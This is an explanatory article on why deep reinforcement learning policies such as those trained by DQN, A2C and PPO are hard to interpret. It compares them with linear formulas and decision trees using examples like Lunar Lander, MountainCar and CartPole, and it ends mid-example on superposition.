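# Why deep reinforcement learning is not transparent, and what that means for explaining it

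## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical score after each action, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more. In deep RL, the agent uses a neural network to make its decisions. The network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, recounts how a group led by Volodymyr Mnih trained such networks in 2013 to play 1980s Atari console games from the raw screen pixels. Researchers have since applied the approach to board games, robot grasping and traffic signals.

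Deep reinforcement learning (RL) agents often choose actions well, but it is harder to understand how they choose them. In their survey *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) wrote that the standard deep RL algorithms "are not transparent by nature", and listed DQN, PPO, DDPG and A2C as examples. They call a model transparent if people can understand it without a second method to explain it, and give linear regression, decision trees and rule-based systems as examples from elsewhere in machine learning. They cared about transparency because people in medicine, finance or defence will want reasons for an agent's actions before they accept the agent, and because developers have trouble debugging a deep RL agent when the fault may lie in the reward, the encoding of the observations, the network or the training algorithm.

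The survey follows that sentence with two more claims. The large majority of work on transparent RL builds a method for one specific task, and on that task the transparent method can usually match the best results, which the survey contrasts with ordinary machine learning. Together, the three claims give a fairly hopeful picture, in which deep RL is opaque by default and making it transparent reduces generality more than performance. Experiments would have to show whether the claim about performance holds. The claims also depend heavily on what "transparent" means and on what sort of thing DQN or PPO is.

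### Landing a spacecraft

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a small simulation that researchers use to test RL algorithms, and it can illustrate all the basic terms. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad.

At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which here consists of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical positions, its horizontal and vertical velocities, its angle, its turning speed, and a yes-or-no value for each of its two legs showing whether that leg touches the ground. The agent picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. The simulator then moves the craft and returns the next state and a *reward*. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and it falls as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each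 frame subtracts 0.3 points if the main engine is on and 0.03 if a side engine is on. A crash subtracts 100 points, and a safe landing adds 100. An attempt counts as a solution if it totals at least 200 points.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. For example, "fire the main engine whenever the craft falls faster than a certain speed, otherwise do nothing" is a policy, though a poor one because it never corrects a tilt. A policy can be a table, a formula, a decision tree or a neural network, and the kind of object it is is called the *policy class*. Many policies are partly random and assign a probability to each action instead of specifying a single action.

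What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 100 points for a safe landing that is still 100 steps away are worth about 37 points now.

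The *Q-value* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Averaging the Q-values over all the actions, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks it, gives the value of the state, $V(s)$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the craft is dropping fast towards the pad. The policy fires the main engine with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.1. The Q-values are 150 points for the main engine, 90 for either side engine and 50 for doing nothing. The value of the state is then 128, so firing the main engine has an advantage of 22 and doing nothing has an advantage of −78.

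### What DQN, A2C and PPO do

DQN (deep Q-network) is the algorithm behind the Atari results. Its network takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, so for the lander it has eight inputs and four outputs. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes takes a random one to explore.

To train the network, one needs something to compare its estimates with, and nobody has a list of true Q-values. DQN makes do with a substitute that it builds from its own estimates. Say that action $a$ in state $s$ has just brought reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. The target is

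$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to shrink the squared gap between $y$ and the current estimate $Q(s,a;\theta)$. If the attempt has just ended, in a crash for instance, there is no next state to value and the target is simply $r$. Correcting one estimate by means of another goes by the name of *bootstrapping*. The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes only now and then. Without it, every adjustment to the estimates would immediately move the target as well.

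Suppose the network's estimate for firing the main engine is 140 points, the step earns 1.2 points, and the older copy's estimate for the best action in the next state is 150. The target is 1.2 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.7, so the update changes the weights to raise the 140 slightly. As Mnih and colleagues point out, a reward directly changes only the estimate for the state and action that led to it, so it takes many updates for the 100 points for landing to affect estimates for states earlier in the descent. DQN also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order.

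Training produces a network that outputs a value for each action. The policy is simply to take the action with the largest value, so there is no separate policy to inspect.

A2C, for advantage actor-critic, trains a policy directly. One network, the *actor*, puts out a probability for each action, and another, the *critic*, estimates the value $V(s)$ of the state. The method descends from the A3C algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, in which many copies of the agent practise in parallel and update shared weights whenever they are ready. A2C is the version in which the copies update together, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that it worked as well or better. The direction in which it changes the actor's weights is

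$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives the action the agent took, $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of that action's advantage, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages over a batch of $N$ steps. For each step, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make the action more probable and multiplies that change by the advantage. Actions that turned out better than the policy's average become more likely, and worse ones less likely. The advantage estimate also uses bootstrapping. It adds the rewards of the next few steps to the critic's value for the state where they end, then subtracts the critic's value for the state where they began.

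An agent uses a critic, rather than just repeating whatever led to a high return, because returns vary so much from state to state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that a reward of 5 can be excellent in one situation and terrible in another. The critic, which the text calls "a learned measuring instrument", supplies the missing context.

PPO, for proximal policy optimization, keeps the actor and the critic and limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Schulman and colleagues had found that repeated updates on the same batch of experience often changed the policy so much that they wrecked it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the probability that the new policy gives to an action and the probability that the old policy gave to it, and maximises

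$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is again the average over the batch and $\epsilon$ is, say, 0.2. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. In the lander example the main engine had a probability of 0.7 and a positive advantage, so the objective keeps growing until that probability reaches 0.84 and is flat from there on: there is nothing more to gain from pushing further. The minimum takes care of changes in the wrong direction. If an update has made a good action much less likely, the clip has no effect and the full loss counts.

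This small device greatly improves performance. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, but −0.39 with no limit, which is worse than acting at random. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still treats PPO as the most prominent algorithm of its kind.

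A2C and PPO both train a policy network and a critic, but only the policy network is needed to land the craft. Standard practice is to discard the critic after training. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) treats this as wasteful and uses the critic to guide a search over possible actions, which is an addition to the usual way of running these agents. The two parts can be hard to separate, however. Mnih and colleagues let the actor and the critic share every layer of the network except the last. Discarding the critic then removes only one output, and the remaining policy still uses inner layers that were trained partly to predict points.

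### Which of the two is opaque

Schulman and colleagues present PPO in fewer than ten lines of pseudocode. The algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantages, improves the objective on that data over several passes, replaces the old policy with the new one, and repeats. Anyone who has followed the formulas above can say what each line is for.

The trained policy is harder to understand than the algorithm that produces it. For their robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, a network of that shape with the lander's eight inputs and four actions has 4,996 weights, and the algorithm doesn't specify what any of them means.

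So "PPO is not transparent" could be about the pseudocode or about the 4,996 numbers. Taken literally, Heuillet and colleagues are talking about algorithms, but they compare these with linear regression and decision trees, which are kinds of model, and attribute those models' strength to a "transparent architecture". Confusing algorithms with models does little harm in ordinary machine learning. "Linear regression" names both a fitting procedure and the formula it fits, and the procedure always produces that kind of formula. The name DQN has also had two uses from the start, covering both the network architecture and the training algorithm.

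The slip does matter for PPO. Its clipped objective doesn't require a network, since $\pi$ can be any policy whose probabilities depend on adjustable numbers. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a method that uses PPO to train a decision tree, leaving the rest of the RL set-up unchanged. "By nature" is therefore too strong for PPO, because much of the opacity comes from the choice of policy class. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) treats understandability as a property of the policy. A policy is inherently understandable when people can interpret it by its form, for example as a set of rules, a tree, an equation or a program.

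The sensible reading of the 2020 claim, then, is that the standard algorithms, as people normally use them, produce networks that nobody can understand by examining the networks alone. Even on this reading, the algorithm itself may not be fully transparent, because a person might know every line of PPO and still be unable to say what kind of policy it will produce on a given task.

The same distinction affects how to read the claim that transparent methods serve only one task each. DQN seems far more general than they do because its algorithm can be reused across tasks. Mnih's group used the same architecture and training procedure for every Atari game, but *Learning to Play* reports that a network trained on one game could not play another well. A trained DQN network is therefore about as narrow as a decision tree for landing the spacecraft. The transparent methods of 2020 mostly lacked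 a procedure that carries over to new problems. Heuillet and colleagues make this point later, when they complain that many methods depend on specific assumptions about the environment.

A more awkward problem with the survey's claim about performance is that its examples stretch the meaning of "transparent". The survey lists DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as throttle settings, as not transparent. Yet one of the three works it cites as transparent methods with state-of-the-art results is an extension of DDPG. This extension trains a team of agents and calculates each agent's share of the team's reward using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Plotting the shares helps explain which agent contributed what, but the policies are still neural networks and are just as hard to read as before. Another of the three works shows which objects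 in an image a network gives weight to. The survey is now counting networks with some kind of built-in explanation as transparent, which is a much easier standard to meet without losing performance than the one in its own definition.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and had asked them to define the term before making the claim. Lipton was writing about supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and deliberately left RL aside, but the definitions carry over to policies without much trouble.

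*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. For the lander, the test is whether someone with a pencil, the eight numbers and the complete policy could work out which engine fires. Lipton notes that a larger model doesn't always take more work to use. A decision tree may have an enormous number of branches, but any single decision follows just one path through them. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but human patience is limited enough that people will disagree by a few orders of magnitude at most.

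*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has a meaning that one can explain by itself. Lipton's example is a node in a medical decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The lander's inputs come fairly close to meeting this standard, since height, speed and tilt are easy to understand. However, the Farama Foundation warns that the units are inconsistent, and one has to multiply the angular velocity by 2.5 to get radians per second. To be decomposable, the model also needs a meaning for every weight and every intermediate result.

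*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. A procedure is transparent in this sense if someone who reads its pseudocode can tell what training will produce, not just follow the steps. With a linear model, people know the shape of the error surface (how the error changes as the parameters change) and can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. With deep networks, they can't guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

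The meaning of this last term has since changed. The 2020 survey takes its taxonomy from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), and Díaz-Rodríguez worked on both. The 2019 paper describes algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to its output, but the reason it gives for failing deep networks is still about training, namely that nobody can fully observe the error surface. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) leaves training out of its definition and requires that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. A neural network ought to pass that test if it is taken literally, because anyone who has the weights can inspect every multiplication. Lipton's original meaning is more useful for RL.

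Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the three properties, so any simulatable model counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They find that linear regression and decision trees can satisfy all three, while every type of neural network they consider fails all three. Lipton does not nest the properties, so the two schemes can classify a small decision tree trained with PPO differently. Under the nested scheme, the tree is transparent in all three ways. Under Lipton's definitions, it may be simulatable, because a person can work through it in a minute, but not algorithmically transparent, because that person had no way of predicting which tree training would produce.

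Lipton contrasts all three kinds of transparency with *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method explains a model after training. This is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged and so doesn't reduce its performance. In one of Lipton's examples, from RL, Samantha Krening and colleagues had one model choose the actions and trained another to turn the first model's representation of the state into verbal explanations of its strategy. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so it learned to produce the sort of thing a player would say. Lipton warns that its explanations may sound plausible without faithfully describing the agent's decisions. People are similar in that nobody can read a decision directly from a brain, and the process people use to explain a choice may be separate from the one they used to make it.

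Saulières keeps this division, calling policies that are readable by design "intrinsic", and reports that researchers still don't agree on how to classify the field beyond it. The next sections test deep RL against each of Lipton's three meanings, starting with the linear formulas and decision trees that set the standard.

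## How a linear or decision-tree policy can be read, and when it cannot

MountainCar is a standard test task in RL. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state consists of two numbers. The position $p$ runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.5, and the velocity $v$ runs from −0.07 to 0.07, with negative values for movement to the left. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for this task, which gives each of the three actions a score:

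$$y_0 = 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575 \quad \text{(push left)}$$

$$y_1 = -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63 \quad \text{(do nothing)}$$

$$y_2 = -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 \quad \text{(push right)}$$

The agent takes the action with the largest score. If the car is at $p = -0.5$ and moving right at $v = 0.02$, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the agent pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

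This follows from the coefficients, which make rightward velocity lower the score for pushing left and raise the score for pushing right. Subtracting the first formula from the third gives the exact boundary, with pushing right scoring higher than pushing left whenever $v$ is greater than about $0.013 + 0.044p$. On the valley floor that cut-off is −0.009, so the agent pushes right if the car is at rest there. High on the left slope, at $p = -1$, it is −0.031, so the agent starts pushing right while the car is still drifting left. This analysis uses only ordinary algebra and covers every state, including ones the car never reached in training.

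A reader can still misread these nine numbers, though. Doing nothing has the largest positive velocity coefficient, but its score starts from −0.63, so on the valley floor a car moving right coasts only above a speed of about 0.067, close to the maximum. Further up the right slope, it coasts at $p = 0.3$ and $v = 0.04$. The sizes of the coefficients are also easy to misread, because velocity has a much smaller range than position. In the first formula, the velocity coefficient is about thirty times as large as the position coefficient, but over their full ranges velocity can shift the score by 4.3 and position by 1.7.

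Whether a reader can understand a policy also depends on how it is written. Kohler and colleagues print the same kind of policy a second time as a program that loads a file and calls a function named "predict", and a reader can learn nothing about the car from that version.

### Following a path through a tree

CartPole is a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and turning speed. In the version that *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical.

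To use a decision tree, one starts at the top, tests the state, and follows the matching branch to the next test until reaching a leaf, which names an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a tree with only four leaves that balances the pole in CartPole. One path through the tree gives the rule "if the pole leans left and is turning further left, push the cart left". This moves the cart back under the pole and swings the pole to the right.

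If the cart were already at the left end of the track, the agent would still push it off the end, because the tree tests only the pole's angle and turning speed. A reader can work this out from the tree alone, for all cart positions at once. Settling the same question for a neural network generally takes far more computation. The flaw seems to matter little in practice, since Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were enough for a nearly perfect score.

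The tree's other two paths cover a pole that leans one way while turning back the other way. In both cases the agent keeps pushing towards the side on which the pole leans, so the four rules together seem close to "push towards the side the pole leans to". That summary ignores the turning speed, and a policy that used only the lean would keep speeding the pole up until it swung past the vertical. Vos and Verwer describe the two halves of the tree as *almost* equal, and the small difference between their cut-offs, which the summary also leaves out, presumably steadies the pole.

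Reading a tree can also expose a fault in a controller that its score does not reveal. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built a tree that imitates a CartPole controller with a perfect score in simulation. The tree showed that the controller's push depended on the cart's position, although in theory the best push does not, and that the controller treated left and right differently. The likely causes are that the cart always started from a similar place in the simulation and the pole usually fell to the left first. Bastani and colleagues warn that the controller may do badly if either of these conditions changes.

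### How far one can predict the result of training

Linear regression has a further advantage, which concerns Lipton's third meaning of transparency, the one about the training procedure. To fit a linear formula with coefficients $w$ to examples $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, one minimises the squared error

$$E(w) = \sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2$$

This error is a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients. If no input is an exact combination of the others, the bowl has a single lowest point at $w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ is the table of inputs and $y$ is the list of answers. Two people who fit the same data will then get the same coefficients, wherever their search starts.

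The MountainCar policy comes from a related method, logistic regression, which fits scores for choosing between categories. Its error surface also has no false low points, but the fit alone doesn't determine a unique answer, because adding the same amount to all three scores changes no decision. The software that Kohler and colleagues used adds a small penalty for large coefficients by default, which selects one solution. In the printed policy, the three position coefficients therefore add up to zero apart from rounding, and so do the three velocity coefficients.

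Kohler and colleagues fitted the formula to actions that a trained network had chosen, so this guarantee of a unique solution applies only to the best linear copy of those actions on those states. That copy may not be the linear policy with the highest return. An agent that learns by trial and error also changes its own data, since a different policy leads to different states.

Decision trees lack even the narrow guarantee. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Practical methods therefore use rules of thumb, typically choosing the test that looks best at each step. The resulting trees can vary a lot. When Bastani and colleagues ran their procedure ten times on the same model of diabetes risk, pairs of trees agreed on about half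 of their nodes on average. With ten times as many samples, they agreed on two thirds.

### Too many numbers, or the wrong ones

Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are automatically interpretable. With enough inputs or levels, they could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For the Atari game Seaquest, for example, Kohler and colleagues used a state of 180 numbers and 18 actions. A linear policy for it has 3,258 coefficients, and every decision uses all of them. A network with two hidden layers of two units each has 422. Such a network might play badly, but a person could calculate its decisions by hand more quickly. The person still wouldn't understand the network's parts, because each unit in the first layer mixes all 180 inputs and the mixture has no obvious meaning. The compact network is therefore more transparent only in its simulatability, if at all.

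Trees become hard to read in a different way, by growing too large. Vos and Verwer also trained a tree for a harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down and the agent earns more for staying near the centre. The tree has 29 nodes, and its first tests divide the track into three zones. In the left zone the agent pushes right, unless the cart is moving left while the pole leans far left and is turning further left, in which case it pushes left to keep the pole from falling. The right zone mirrors this, although nothing in the training required symmetry. For the central zone, Vos and Verwer only list the inputs that matter, and they concede that the tree is possibly too large to interpret exactly. Near-optimal scores on this task required a tree with at least 64 leaves. In a balanced tree of that size, each decision needs only six tests, so a person could still check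 any one action after losing track of the policy as a whole.

A policy can also be short and hard to read. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) gives a CartPole policy with a single test, which pushes left if

$$2.39 \le \frac{x_0}{x_2^2} + \frac{3.50}{x_3^2} \le 5.06$$

and right otherwise. Here $x_0$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the cart's position, the pole's angle and its turning speed, all rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. According to the paper, the condition always holds when the pole is falling left, that is, when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are near 1. That isn't quite right. If both equal 1 and $x_0$ is 1.8, the sum is 5.3 and the agent pushes right. If the people who published the formula can misread it, its length is a poor guide to how readable it is.

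The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs vaccination partly stands in for being at risk. Similarly, in the CartPole controller that Bastani and colleagues examined, the cart's position was closely related to its velocity because every run began in a similar place. The controller could use either one to choose an action, so a test on position may really be a test on velocity.

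When the input is an image, individual pixels have no stable meaning. A tree could test whether the pixel in row 40, column 62 is brighter than some value, and anyone could carry out that test. But the pixel may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next, so the test doesn't correspond to anything in the game. Vos and Verwer left out image-based tasks for this reason. Saulières describes a workaround in which a separate step first finds the characters and objects in the image, and the tree then uses their positions. This makes the tree readable again, but the explanation depends on whether the first step found the right objects.

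### Conditions that don't matter

The usual way to explain a tree's decision is to list the tests along its path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) showed that this list often contains conditions that made no difference. One of its examples, from a textbook, is a tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. It predicts that they skip long posts, read short posts that start a new thread, and read short follow-up posts only if they know the author. When they read a short follow-up by a known author, the path lists all three conditions, but "follow-up" is irrelevant because they would also have read a short post that started a new thread. Someone who took the path at face value would wrongly conclude that the person would have skipped the post if it had started a new thread.

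Paths can contain redundant conditions even in trees that researchers have designed to be as small as possible. Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions on 55% to 75% of the paths in published examples of such trees, and in one path three of the five conditions were unnecessary. They also proved that redundancy is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a rule might output yes if at least one of $m$ inputs is on. A tree has to check the inputs one after another, so its longest path to a yes records $m - 1$ inputs that are off before the one that is on, even though that last input alone is enough to determine the answer.

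Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. This is a fair criticism of reading out a path as the explanation, but it is less damaging to trees themselves. A path with redundant conditions is still correct, since every state that meets its conditions gets the same action. One can remove the redundant conditions by dropping each condition in turn and restoring it only if a path to a different action becomes possible. Izza and colleagues' algorithms do this in negligible time.

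### What people can do with these models

Kohler and colleagues summarise earlier user studies, which found that people understand decision trees more easily than linear models, neural networks, or "oblique" trees, whose tests use weighted sums of several inputs. Model size also affected how easily people understood models of the same class. Citing the survey literature, Kohler and colleagues caution that such findings are specific to particular users, applications and definitions of interpretability.

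Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. For diabetes risk, the students answered questions about either a tree with 31 nodes or a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules where each rule applies only if all the earlier ones don't match. They were more accurate with the tree, although it was much larger. The biggest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the model applied to a certain group of patients, which 91% got right with the tree and 65% with the list. People lose track of the earlier rules when they read a rule list. For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues compared a tree with an unordered set of rules and found no significant difference.

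Only one of these studies compared trees with something like a network on an RL task. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three CartPole policies: a tree, a rule list and a simplified network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five states and then rated it. They rated the tree and the list clearly higher than the network and finished faster with them. Silva and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, so the study doesn't show that people understood the tree and the list better. To make the task easier, they had reduced the network's weights to on-or-off values and removed its non-linear steps, which left a linear model written in layers. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on the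 task.

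## Why a trained network cannot be read from its weights

Size is the usual explanation for why a trained network can't be read from its weights, but it is only part of the reason. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls it "intractable to track and explain each parameter" of a deep network, yet networks small enough to print on a few pages are unreadable too.

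### Counting the weights

The Atari network that Mnih's group published in 2015 takes in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its first three layers are made of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and do the same calculation at every position. Each of the next 512 units combines all the outputs of the last filters, and the final layer gives a Q-value for each of up to 18 actions.

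| Layer | Numbers it puts out | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input: four frames of 84 × 84 pixels | 28,224 | 0 |
| 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 12,800 | 8,224 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 5,184 | 32,832 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 3,136 | 36,928 |
| 512 units, each connected to all 3,136 numbers | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| One output per action | 18 | 9,234 |
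| Total | | 1,693,362 |

The counts include the constant that each filter or unit adds to its sum. About 95% of the weights are in one layer. The network clearly fails Lipton's test of simulatability, because one decision takes about 9.4 million multiplications. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about three years to choose one joystick move.

The usual network for landing the spacecraft is far smaller. *Policy Networks*, a documentation page for the widely used RL library Stable Baselines3, gives the default for PPO, A2C and DQN as two hidden layers of 64 units. PPO gives the actor and the critic separate layers, so the lander's network has 9,797 weights, of which 4,996 are used to choose the action. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained this default agent and concluded that its roughly 10,000 parameters "offer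 no insight into the decision-making logic".

At ten seconds per multiplication, working out one of the lander's decisions by hand takes about thirteen and a half hours. Someone who did this would know that the agent fires the left engine in that state, but not why, or what it would do if the craft tilted slightly more. In the linear MountainCar policy, a reader could see the effect of velocity from its coefficient, but a network has no such coefficient. An example with two hidden units is enough to show why.

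### Two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a + b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a - b) \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. Suppose the agent pushes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

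| State $(a, b)$ | Units that are on | Score | Effect of raising $a$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | both | $2b = 1$ | none |
| (−0.2, 0.5) | $h_1$ | $a + b = 0.3$ | raises the score |
| (0.2, −0.5) | $h_2$ | $b - a = -0.7$ | lowers the score |
| (−1, 0.5) | neither | 0 | none |

The weight from $a$ is +1 in both hidden units, yet raising $a$ can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on which units are on, which depends on both $a$ and $b$. If the two units output their sums unchanged, the score would be $2b$ whatever the value of $a$.

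A reader can still understand this network by going through the four cases. The sign of $b$ sets the direction of the push, and $a$ sets its strength, with the score at full strength when $a$ is large and fading to zero as $a$ falls. So non-linearity alone doesn't make a model unreadable. Decision trees are non-linear too, and the effect of one input in a tree can depend on the others. But the reader of a network has to find the cases first, because they aren't written down as they are in a tree, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

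### How many cases there are

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula. The set of states that share a formula is a *linear region*. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) gives the largest number of regions that one layer of $n$ ReLU units can make from $d$ inputs:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

For two units and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the example. For 64 units and the lander's eight inputs, it gives about 5.1 billion. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) restates the result that, for networks with more than one layer, multiplying the layers' counts gives an upper limit. For two layers of 64 units, that limit is about 26 billion billion.

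These limits are much higher than the counts observed along the paths that trained policies take. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train ReLU policies of 18 different shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units, on four simulated movement tasks. They counted how often the agent crossed from one region into another during an episode. For a given distance travelled, the number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units, and extra depth added only a little. This was consistent with earlier work on image classifiers, which had found about one crossing per unit along a straight line through the input space. At that rate, the formula in a network with 128 units changes on the order of a hundred times along a line.

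Cohan and colleagues found that the number of region crossings along the finished agent's path rose by only about 50% over training, and a test on LunarLander showed a similar gradual rise. They had expected training to add many regions in the states that the agent visits often, since smaller regions allow finer control. An untrained network, which moves the robot more or less at random, already has about two thirds as many crossings along that path as a trained one. The region count is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the learned behaviour is, and a better measure of how much work it takes a person to read the network case by case.

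Some of that work may be unnecessary, because different cases can share a formula. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three units. Its units have seven possible on-off patterns, but the whole network only computes

$$\max(-y,\, \min(0,\, -x))$$

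which uses three formulas: $0$, $-x$ and $-y$. Unfortunately, there is no generally fast way to find such simplifications. Stargalla and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers it is already NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one region. In other words, no known method can always tell quickly whether a network is just a linear formula in disguise.

PPO networks often have no linear regions. Schulman and colleagues used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. With tanh, the effect of an input changes gradually from state to state, so there is no finite list of cases to work through.

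### Units that nobody assigned a meaning

The people who built the lander chose horizontal velocity as its third input, but nobody chooses what each hidden unit stands for. Training changes the weights to improve the outputs, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. In the two-unit example, multiplying both weights into $h_1$ by ten and dividing its weight in the score by ten would leave the score the same in every state. Swapping the two units along with their weights would also leave it the same. The size of a single weight and the position of a unit therefore have no meaning on their own.

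A unit may still happen to track something people can name, such as whether the craft is about to touch down. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks, notes that units with one clear meaning often sit in the same layer as units that respond to several unrelated things. It attributes the mixed units to *superposition*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, defines this as a layer representing many more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network tracks, and the number of dimensions is normally the number of units in the layer.

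To fit the extra features in, the network represents each one by a *direction*, a particular mixture of activity across the units. With two units, any pattern of activity is a point on a plane. Two features can have directions at right angles, so later layers can read either one without interference from the other. A third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of these. This causes errors only when the overlapping features are present together, so there are few errors if that rarely happens.

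In RL the agent's choices affect which features occur together. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) worked out what this can lead to in a small example. An agent chooses option S or E. Two of three features then appear, and the agent must reproduce their values from a representation with only two dimensions. Errors reduce its reward. After S, feature 3 appears with feature 1 or 2, and after E, feature 1 appears with feature 2 or 3.

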